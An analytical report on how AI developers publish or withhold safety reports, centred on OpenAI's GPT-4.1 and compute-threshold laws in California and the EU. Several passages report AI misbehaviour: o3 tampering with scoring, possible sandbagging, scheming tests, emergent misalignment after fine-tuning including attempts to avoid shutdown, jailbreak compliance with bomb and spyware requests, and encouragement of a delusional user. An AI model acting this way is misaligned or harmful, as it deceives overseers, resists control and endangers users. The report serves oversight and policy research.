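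This was more informative than the April statement because it named a reference model and gave criteria people could check. The published benchmarks support the comparison with o3. OpenAI reported 83.3% for o3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 66.3% for GPT-4.1. On SWE-bench Verified, where models try to fix real software bugs, o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%.

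However, o3 and its system card came out on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, so developers could not consult the card when they first got GPT-4.1. OpenAI did not make the comparison publicly for another four weeks. Someone who accepted Heidecke's reasoning could then infer that GPT-4.1 was below the High threshold in all three of OpenAI's risk areas, because OpenAI had found that o3 was. But a comparison of intelligence does not show how easily users can get GPT-4.1 to break its rules.

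On the day of Heidecke's posts, OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as an alternative to o3 and o4-mini for everyday coding, in a post quoted by Windows Central. This is compatible with Heidecke's posts, since a weaker model can be the better choice for routine work if it is faster. But it shows that a model can replace frontier models in practice without matching them on the hardest tests.

GPT-4.1 stayed in ChatGPT for about nine months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model there on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for now.

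### What the Safety Evaluations Hub showed

OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub on the same day that GPT-4.1 entered ChatGPT. It gave the public its first official safety results for the model, 30 days after the API release. eWeek listed five of GPT-4.1's scores, and eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025) gave the ranges for all the models on the hub:

- On ordinary requests for forbidden content, 0.99 of GPT-4.1's replies were acceptable, about the same as for most of the other models.
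- Against jailbreaks written by people, it scored 0.96, in a range from 0.90 to 1.00.
- Against StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreak techniques, it scored 0.23. The range was 0.23 to 0.85, so no model on the hub did worse.
- On two tests of factual accuracy, SimpleQA and PersonQA, it scored 0.40 and 0.63. The best models scored 0.59 and 0.70.

In February's GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) explains that its StrongReject score counts only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each forbidden request, so GPT-4.1's score doesn't mean that 77% of jailbreaks work on it. The measure is meant to be harsh, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also did badly in that card, scoring 0.37 and 0.34, though o1, a reasoning model, scored 0.87. Still, GPT-4.1 appears to have resisted jailbreaks less well than the models it was replacing, and customers who switched to it in April couldn't have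 learned this from OpenAI.

OpenAI presented the hub as a supplement to system cards. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes the company describing the results as "a subset of our safety evaluation results". According to the hub's introduction, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, system cards give safety metrics at launch and the hub keeps them up to date. GPT-4.1 had no system card for the hub to update.

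The GPT-4.5 card gives a good idea of what was missing. OpenAI published it less than seven weeks before releasing GPT-4.1, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the API. The card included several things that the hub did not.

The first was a set of tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 more than 100 hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each. The model solved 53% of the high-school-level challenges, 16% of the university-level ones and 2% of the professional-level ones. In biology, OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The Safety Advisory Group then rated the model medium risk overall, and OpenAI published the rating for each area.

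The card also reported work by outside testers. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave GPT-4.5 goals to pursue at all costs in situations where scheming was the best strategy. GPT-4.5 scored between GPT-4o and o1 on these tests. METR had access to an earlier version of the model for seven days and estimated that it had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person around 30 minutes. METR warned that tests on a finished model can provide only limited assurance, partly because a model might deliberately underperform.

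Finally, the card had a second group of jailbreak tests, based on attacks that had worked against earlier models. GPT-4.5 gave acceptable replies to only 51% of one set, although it scored 0.99 on the ordinary test for forbidden content. A bank or hospital choosing a model would have wanted to know whether GPT-4.1 had a similar gap. The company SplxAI ran its own tests on GPT-4.1 in April, but OpenAI never published its results for GPT-4.1 on tests of this kind.

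### GPT-4.1 under the different definitions

OpenAI didn't say which definition of "frontier" it had used for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's benchmark tables and other developers' published scores are enough to apply the definitions based on comparison with other models.

The Seoul commitments, which OpenAI joined in May 2024, cover models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. By that definition, GPT-4.1 was not frontier in general ability. It scored 66.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75.7% for o1, 77.2% for o3-mini and 84.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out three weeks earlier. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%, while o1 scored 74.3%, o3-mini 87.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.0%.

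The answer is less clear on narrower benchmarks. OpenAI's launch post reports that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41.0% for o1, 49.3% for o3-mini and 38.0% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems, but counting them all as failures would only lower GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%. GPT-4.1 also set a record of 72.0% on a test of understanding long videos. But it did not lead the industry in coding, since Google reported 63.8% on SWE-bench for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

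**The Frontier Model Forum's membership definition** includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. When GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, the strongest models of that age included Claude 3 Opus, for which Anthropic had reported 50.4% on GPQA and 86.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% and 90.2%, so it qualifies. GPT-4o was 11 months old, but including it would not change the result, because OpenAI's launch post claimed that GPT-4.1 beat it "across the board".

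GPT-4.1 mini probably qualifies, with 65.0% on GPQA Diamond and 87.5% on MMLU, although developers run these tests in slightly different ways. GPT-4.1 nano does not qualify, because it scored 80.1% on MMLU. OpenAI helped found the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's definition does not require it to publish anything. The Forum also uses "frontier AI" in a narrower sense, for the models that "constitute the state of the art", and GPT-4.1 fits that less well.

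GPT-4.1 would also have counted as frontier under the one-year test of Brundage and colleagues, as it does under the Forum's membership definition. The best reported score on GPQA first passed GPT-4.1's in September 2024, when OpenAI reported 73.3% for o1-preview, so GPT-4.1 was about seven months behind on that benchmark. OpenAI could not have used this test at the time, because Brundage and colleagues published their definition in 2026.

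Nobody outside OpenAI can confidently apply a compute definition. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, the training data or the training methods, so both inputs to the formula for training compute are missing. Outsiders also can't apply a definition based on dangerous capability, because OpenAI published no results from the relevant tests.

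OpenAI's statement was therefore defensible under the strict Seoul wording but false under the two wider definitions. Readers could have judged this in April if OpenAI had published a short note naming the definition it used and the models it compared GPT-4.1 with.

### GPT-4.5 had the same label and a full report

OpenAI had already described GPT-4.5 this way. It released that model as a research preview on 27 February 2025, together with the system card discussed above. The card's section on dangerous capabilities began, "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM". OpenAI said this was because the model had no new frontier capabilities compared with its reasoning models. GPT-4.5 also did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the tests for dangerous abilities.

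Fortune (2025) quoted the sentence in its launch coverage, and OpenAI then removed it. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an analysis in an AI research newsletter, records that the public saw the card before the launch event and that the updated version in OpenAI's launch post no longer had the line. OpenAI's web page for the card, *GPT-4.5 system card*, has only the introduction, which never contained the line. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the edit, so it's unclear whether it changed its mind about the designation or just disliked the wording.

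The newsletter Interconnects disagreed with OpenAI's description of GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model, mainly because it was the largest model the public had ever been able to test. Interconnects guessed, with large error bars, that GPT-4.5 had five times as many parameters as GPT-4 and twice as much training data, which would mean about ten times the training compute. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are roughly right, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is above the threshold California later adopted, so GPT-4.5 would probably have counted as frontier under a compute rule.

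OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.5 weakens the April explanation. The spokesperson implied that GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it wasn't frontier, yet OpenAI had just published a full card for GPT-4.5, which it also said wasn't frontier. It may have had good reasons to treat them differently. GPT-4.5 was a new and much larger model, and the 2023 framework's rule on effective compute probably required tests for it. But GPT-4.1 had the larger role. OpenAI announced that it would turn off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July 2025 because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost. Developers who followed this advice switched to a model that had no safety report.

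### Reports that came late

In other cases the developer published a report, but only after people had been using the model for weeks. Whether the model was designated as frontier was not the issue in any of these cases.

OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card on 25 February, when it extended the product to cheaper plans. According to the card, OpenAI had completed its safety tests before the first launch, so only publication was late. Until then, the first users had to rely on a product announcement. The card was available before most subscribers got access, which partly justifies the timing, though OpenAI did not describe publishing before wider access as a rule.

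Google said it delayed the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental. The model came out on 25 March 2025 and the card on 16 April. This was earlier than Google's stated policy required, since the model did not become generally available until June. But the card was only a few pages long and didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The Seoul text sets no deadline and is loose enough to allow either position.

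xAI waited longest. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, called it the most intelligent model in the world, and published no safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, which is unusual between rivals. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results did not come out until the model card of 20 August. A company can hardly describe a model as the best in the world and also as below the frontier, and xAI did not try to. It simply gave no reason for the delay.

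| Release | Release date | Report date | Delay | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | None known |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None | Not applicable; first card called the model "not a frontier model" |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Experimental release |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No report; some scores on the hub from 14 May 2025 | Not applicable | Not a frontier model |
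| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None known |
| OpenAI update to ChatGPT's default model | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 24 days | None known |

Delays of three to six weeks matter more for a model than for most products, because many customers choose a model in the first days after its release, when it also gets the most attention from reporters and researchers. A late report still gives outsiders something to check against the model's later behaviour. If a company decides that no report is due, outsiders may never get the information.

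The reasons also call for different remedies. A rule requiring a report at first public access, whatever the release is called, would deal with experimental labels and unexplained delays. It would not have helped with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI held that the obligation didn't apply. To cover that case, the rule would need to define "frontier" in a way the developer can't adjust, or include models below the frontier.

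### Transparency scores across companies

Single cases do not show how common missing or late reports are. The broadest regular comparison of developers' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its academic partners. It scores developers on 100 indicators, which cover training data, compute, risks, safeguards and how people use the model. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The index found companies most secretive about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release.

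Part of the fall may reflect changes in the index. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and included some companies, such as xAI, for the first time, so the two averages are not fully comparable.

The index also shows that a published card can say little about some subjects. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquires training data. The passage on this in the o3 and o4-mini system card says only that the data came from the public internet, partners, users and the company's own trainers. A simple count of cards would treat that passage as a disclosure.

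But the index can't be used to count missing reports, because it assesses each company on its flagship model. For OpenAI, it drew on the card for o3 and o4-mini. A company could therefore score well while releasing other widely used models, such as GPT-4.1, without any report. A better count would list every general-purpose model that a company released in a year, with the dates of first public access and of the report.

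### Where practice has improved

OpenAI's coverage of smaller models has improved since GPT-4.1. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, lists a very small developer model as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano. The card focuses on the two main GPT-5 models, but an appendix gives evaluations of the others. The developer model therefore had some published safety results at launch, unlike GPT-4.1 nano.

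OpenAI has also begun to report on the fast versions that most people use. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) is separate from the main GPT-5.5 card. It covers tests for forbidden content, images, jailbreaks, health questions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also includes simulated conversations with users in mental distress. A fast everyday model can pose these ordinary consumer risks whether or not it is at the frontier.

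By November 2026, the reports on OpenAI's deployment safety page covered a wider range. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-6 series, had received two updates in October, each with its own document. The page also listed reports for GPT-6 Cyber, the voice model GPT-Live-1.1, an image generator, and a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Few people would call an image classifier a frontier model, so the label no longer seems to determine whether OpenAI publishes a report. But the list can't show whether every release got a report, because it includes only those that did.

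Other developers have become more punctual. Google's framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, addressed the main omission in the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. xAI's cards for Grok 4 Fast, in September 2025, and Grok 4.1, in November, have the same dates as the releases. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, may explain some of the improvement that year, but the improvements of autumn 2025 came before the law applied.

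## What outsiders cannot know when no report is published

OpenAI eventually justified the lack of a report on GPT-4.1 by comparing the model with o3, a more capable model that it had assessed. Any developer with a strong flagship can make the same case for its weaker models, and it is the best argument for leaving a release out. It has four premises:

1. The company has properly assessed a stronger model and found its risks acceptable.
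2. The new model is no more capable than the stronger one in any dangerous field.
3. A less capable model is no more likely to cause harm.
4. Customers get the new model on the same terms and with the same safeguards.

If all four are true, the new model adds no risk, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could do at least as well with the stronger one. The public would then learn little from a separate report, provided the company had published its report on the stronger model.

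### The upper limit of dangerous ability

The argument works best for catastrophic misuse, where developers test the most a model can do and disregard its refusals. If o3 can't help a novice enough to make a biological weapon even when it cooperates fully, a model that knows less biology and reasons less well almost certainly can't either, however easy it is to jailbreak.

OpenAI's assessment of o3 is well documented. In the joint system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the three risk areas. The company gave American and British government testers early access, and METR spent 15 days testing earlier versions.

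It is harder to show that GPT-4.1 was weaker in every dangerous field, especially from the system cards available at its release. Outsiders could not conclude from the o1 and GPT-4.5 cards that its hacking ability was already covered, because GPT-4.1 beat both models at fixing software bugs. The best available reference was the card for deep research, a product that ran on an early version of o3 but had its own tools. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by publishing GPT-4.1's scores on the company's biology and hacking tests.

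### Behaviour

A model with less knowledge than another can still be more likely to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic found evidence of this in June and July 2025, when it and OpenAI tested each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

An AI auditor based on Claude Opus 4 played the user in simulated conversations, starting from 250 prompts. It could write the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and sometimes used it to encourage cooperation. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, almost always blind to which model it was scoring. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

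On most of the tests, o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with misuse. They helped with requests for bomb recipes, spyware and plans for terrorist attacks, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were especially likely to end up encouraging users who seemed delusional. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 praised the courage of a simulated user who had stopped taking an antipsychotic and believed an acquaintance could put out street lights by walking under them.

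These results might not match what real customers would have received, because the companies had relaxed some of the filters outside the models. Bowman and colleagues used software built for Claude and warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful. In a separate experiment, a second auditor searched each model for failures 50 times without set scenarios, and o3 did no better than the Claude models. o3 also refused more harmless requests than the others, though only in about 4% of these extreme scenarios. Still, the main experiment contradicts the premise that a less capable model is no more likely to cause harm, at least for crimes such as fraud that don't require exceptional ability.

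OpenAI's own tests of o3 and o4-mini show that differences in behaviour do not follow a simple pattern. The joint card also gives scores for the older o1:

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task the model completes half the time (METR) | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 15 min | Not given |
| Acceptable replies to StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Follows the system message when the developer's message conflicts with it | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
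| As a maths tutor, refuses to give a student the answer | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| False answers about people (PersonQA; lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

o4-mini was only slightly less capable than o3 on METR's measure and resisted known jailbreaks about equally well, but it was much worse at putting its standing instructions first. o3, meanwhile, gave false answers about people twice as often as its predecessor. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In a task that asked it to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

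Readers can't reliably make the same comparison for GPT-4.1 by collecting scores from different documents. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, far below o3's 0.97. But OpenAI reported o1's score on that test as 0.87 in the GPT-4.5 card and 0.97 in the o3 card, so either the test or the model had changed in between.

### Price, speed and access

In April 2025, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for GPT-4.1, a fifth of its prices for o3. GPT-4.1 also answered faster, because it did not reason at length first. A low price matters to a spammer or fraudster who needs thousands of messages that are merely adequate. But GPT-4.1's low price probably added little risk, since GPT-4o mini was already cheaper and OpenAI cut o3's prices to match GPT-4.1's in June.

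GPT-4.1 could also take in about a million tokens at once, five times as many as o3. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that an attacker can weaken a model's refusals by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. Nobody has shown that GPT-4.1 was unusually vulnerable to this, but tests of o3 could not have ruled it out.

OpenAI required some developers to verify their organisations before using o3, but doesn't seem to have required this for GPT-4.1. More importantly, it let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 but not o3, and its Preparedness Framework treats fine-tuning access as a possible reason for a new assessment.

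### What fine-tuning revealed about GPT-4.1

Outside researchers have since used this access to study GPT-4.1. In February 2025, before GPT-4.1 was released, a group led by Owain Evans reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which the group called emergent misalignment. In the training examples, an inexperienced user asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. When the researchers then asked the model neutral questions, such as what it thought about humans and AI, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans or expressed admiration for Nazis.

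Two control experiments suggest that the model learned from the apparent malice of the examples. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had a good reason to ask for it. Unlike a jailbroken model, the model still refused most harmful requests.

The original paper could not have included GPT-4.1. Nine days after the model's release, Evans (2025) reported in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at substantially higher rates than GPT-4o. The work was unpublished and he gave no figures. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) later repeated the experiment with the same training data. They asked each model eight open questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned. After training on insecure code,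 GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9, while GPT-4o fell from 93.2 to 67.7. After training on secure code, GPT-4.1 scored 93.6.

*School of Reward Hacks*, an August 2025 paper by Mia Taylor and colleagues, found a similar effect from much milder training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure. The paper's dataset has 1,073 tasks, only 100 of which involve coding, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses it. Each prompt describes a grading method that is easy to game, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) explains. For example, the task might be to write a summary for a grader that counts keywords, and the hack would be to fill the summary with keywords. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen models on such hacks. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned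 answers on unrelated subjects and tried to avoid being shut down.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced both effects, mainly in GPT-4.1. Taylor was one of the researchers, so the study was not a fully independent check of the reward-hacking result. The researchers also caused some misalignment with data that was merely odd, in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. A business could therefore cause the problem by accident. A simple remedy was to add the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leave it out when using the model. This probably works because the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less.

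An ordinary system card might well have missed these results. OpenAI's cards of early 2025 didn't include such experiments, and emergent misalignment had been public for only about two months when GPT-4.1 came out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also scored almost identically in Costa and Vicente's test before fine-tuning, so customers did not receive a misaligned model. The results still show a risk that no assessment of o3 could cover, because customers could not fine-tune o3.

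### A detailed study of a weaker model

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models with open weights, which anyone could download and modify. Neither was OpenAI's best model, but the company published a model card and a separate study of the worst that attackers might do with the larger one.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

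The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human expert baseline of 20%, partly because it no longer refused. Compared with o3, the retrained version scored one point higher on another biology test and lower on the rest of OpenAI's tests. It did about as well as o3 on average on four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

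The hacking version improved little and scored below o3 on the contests. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking version would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss remained below o3 overall, and o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI had cited almost the same comparison for GPT-4.1 in May, but this time it tested the dangerous abilities directly and published the results. The extra work was justified because a developer cannot recall open weights. But the study's training sets were small, and the researchers did not give rival open models the same training, so they may have underestimated what those models could do.

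Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of open releases, so they recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

### Who uses safety reports

Businesses need to know how a new model differs from the one they already use, which may not be the developer's most capable model. In April 2025, SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o. Its report, *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), describes a chatbot for an invented financial firm, with detailed security instructions originally written for GPT-4o. SplxAI's researchers ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on both models, in 11 categories such as leaked data and phishing.

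With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-4o according to SplxAI's summary, and three times as often according to the main text. Small edits based on OpenAI's advice did not help, and according to the summary they made the results worse. When the researchers wrote instructions from scratch, GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, told CyberScoop that this took his team four to five hours.

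SplxAI had a commercial interest in the result, did not publish its full list of scenarios, and did not try the new instructions on GPT-4o. The finding was still useful to a bank that planned to change models, and o3's system card would not have contained it. OpenAI's launch post did not mention any need to rewrite instructions, though the company published a guide afterwards. Neither SplxAI nor CyberScoop named a business that was harmed by switching.

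Outside researchers use safety reports to compare developers and their models and to find gaps in the evidence. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for example, presents 28 reports from nine developers as a set of trading cards. Its OpenAI cards go from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August, with none for GPT-4.1. Without a report, researchers have to run the tests themselves or wait for someone else to. Anthropic published its results for GPT-4.1 on 27 August 2025, 135 days after the model's release.

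Regulators may have sources other than a published report. Government testers in the United States and Britain got access to o3 and o4-mini before release, and an agency with legal powers can demand documents. Legislators and agencies without such access have less information. For example, the British parliamentarians based their complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro on when and how Google had reported on it.

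An incident investigator would want to know what a model's developer knew at launch. If an agent running on o3 falsified a performance test, an investigator could find METR's result in the system card and establish that OpenAI knew of similar behaviour. GPT-4.1 has no equivalent record from the day of release, though no public investigation appears to have stalled so far for lack of one.

### What a report costs

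Some tests require a lot of expert time. For one of the biology tests used on gpt-oss, OpenAI had scientists write out laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. It received more than 100, kept 52, and had 12 biologists with doctorates answer the questions to set a human baseline. But most of that work goes into building the test, and running it on another model takes much less. Publishing the results takes even less work if the developer has already done the tests. OpenAI must have had some safety results for GPT-4.1 by mid-May 2025, when it put them on its Safety Evaluations Hub.

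Outside testing takes longer, and 15 days is a long time for a company that releases a model every few weeks. Waiting can also do harm. If OpenAI had held back its October 2025 update to ChatGPT until the addendum was ready, people in distress would have been left with the worse version for another three weeks. A company could avoid most of these problems by publishing its automated results at launch and adding outside results later.

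Safety reports can reveal hazardous details, but this risk is manageable. Wallace and colleagues described only in general terms how they made gpt-oss more dangerous, and they did not release the retrained model. Bowman and colleagues removed the name of a biological weapon and the instructions for making it from a conversation with GPT-4.1, so readers could see that the model had complied without learning anything useful to an attacker.

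Getting people to read the reports is harder. Free Systems counts about 28,000 words in the GPT-6 Astra card, or roughly two hours of reading. If every minor release came with a report that long, most customers would ignore these reports and could easily miss an important warning.

### A short comparative report

For a release that really is weaker than a model already assessed, two or three pages would be enough. The report would come out on the day of release and contain:

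- the name and version of the stronger model, a link to its published report, and the reasons for choosing it;
- both models' scores on the same automated tests for dangerous abilities, with refusals removed;
- both models' scores on jailbreaks, forbidden content, conflicting instructions and false statements, together with those of the older model that customers are likely to replace;
- differences in price, speed, length of input, fine-tuning, outside safeguards and who can get access;
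- a list of what the developer did not test.

The joint card for o3 and o4-mini already does much of this by printing the scores side by side. A company would also need to decide in advance how much worse a result must be before it runs fuller tests. For GPT-4.1, a report of this kind could have shown in April 2025 whether the model was less capable than o3 in biology and hacking. It would probably have revealed the poor jailbreak score a month earlier and might have warned customers to rewrite their instructions.

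A safety report comparing GPT-4.1 with a stronger model would not have revealed emergent misalignment unless OpenAI had thought to test for it. It also could not show that the original assessment of the stronger model was sound. The developer would still choose which model to compare against, and that choice can change the reader's impression. For example, GPT-4.1 looks only slightly less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-4.5, but far less resistant than o1.

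## Laws that require disclosure above a training-compute threshold

Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover a model based on how much computation was used to train it, whether or not its developer calls it frontier. This largely removes the developer's choice of comparison when it omits a safety report because a stronger model already has one. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and New York's will be the same. The EU's is 10^25 FLOP, although a company can argue that its model should not count.

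### What California counts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must have broad training data, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only predicts protein shapes would probably fall outside the law, however much compute its developer used.

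The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". It also includes integer operations, so a developer can't get under the threshold by switching to them.

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more compute than the threshold. But it must publish a report only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving the model to an outside group mainly so that the group can evaluate it does not count as deployment.

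### The transparency report

The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If the law had been in force in 2025, it would have prohibited delays like the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 42 days for Grok 4, provided those models were above the threshold. Labeling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental would not have exempted Google, because a model that the public can use is already deployed.

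The basic report can fit on half a page and need not mention any dangers. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

Large frontier developers have to add more. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Its report must also summarise:

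- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took under its safety framework.

Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are well above the revenue threshold. But a new company with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue could train the world's most capable model and have to publish only the half page.

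A system card that contains the required information satisfies the law, so established companies could keep their existing format. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer therefore doesn't have to report how often a model gives false answers, how it treats people in distress, or how easily users can jailbreak it, unless the developer's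 own framework makes the result part of a catastrophic-risk assessment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the required disclosures.

### What California left open

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The company still makes the decision, but it must now publish its rule in advance and follow it. Smaller frontier developers have no framework in which to publish such a rule, so neither they nor the public have a definition of the phrase.

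Most releases are updates to existing models, and the compute threshold doesn't determine which updates need a report. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then releases five fine-tuned versions over a year. All five count as frontier models, because the original run is part of each version's total compute. But whether any of them needs a report depends on whether it is "new" or "substantially modified".

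The law also doesn't specify how to count training compute in difficult cases. If a developer abandons a training run halfway and reuses part of the result, or uses one model to generate training data for another, it is unclear how much of the earlier compute counts toward the finished model's total.

The transparency report does not have to include the model's training compute. If a company releases a model without a report, the public can't tell whether the model is below the threshold or the company has broken the law.

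According to the committee, amendments narrowed the bill by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, and raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

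### The European presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties, if the model has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is close to the Seoul wording. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The total includes compute used for work meant to improve the model before release. The Act's recitals give the examples of pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produces for use in training.

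The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after the provider learns that it will. For a planned training run, that can be months before release. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model doesn't present systemic risk despite the compute. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025), this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

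The European Commission's *Article 51* also allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A cheap model well below the state of the art could qualify because many companies depend on it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

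The law requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of business secrets. The list would tell outsiders which models are covered, which they can't find out in California.

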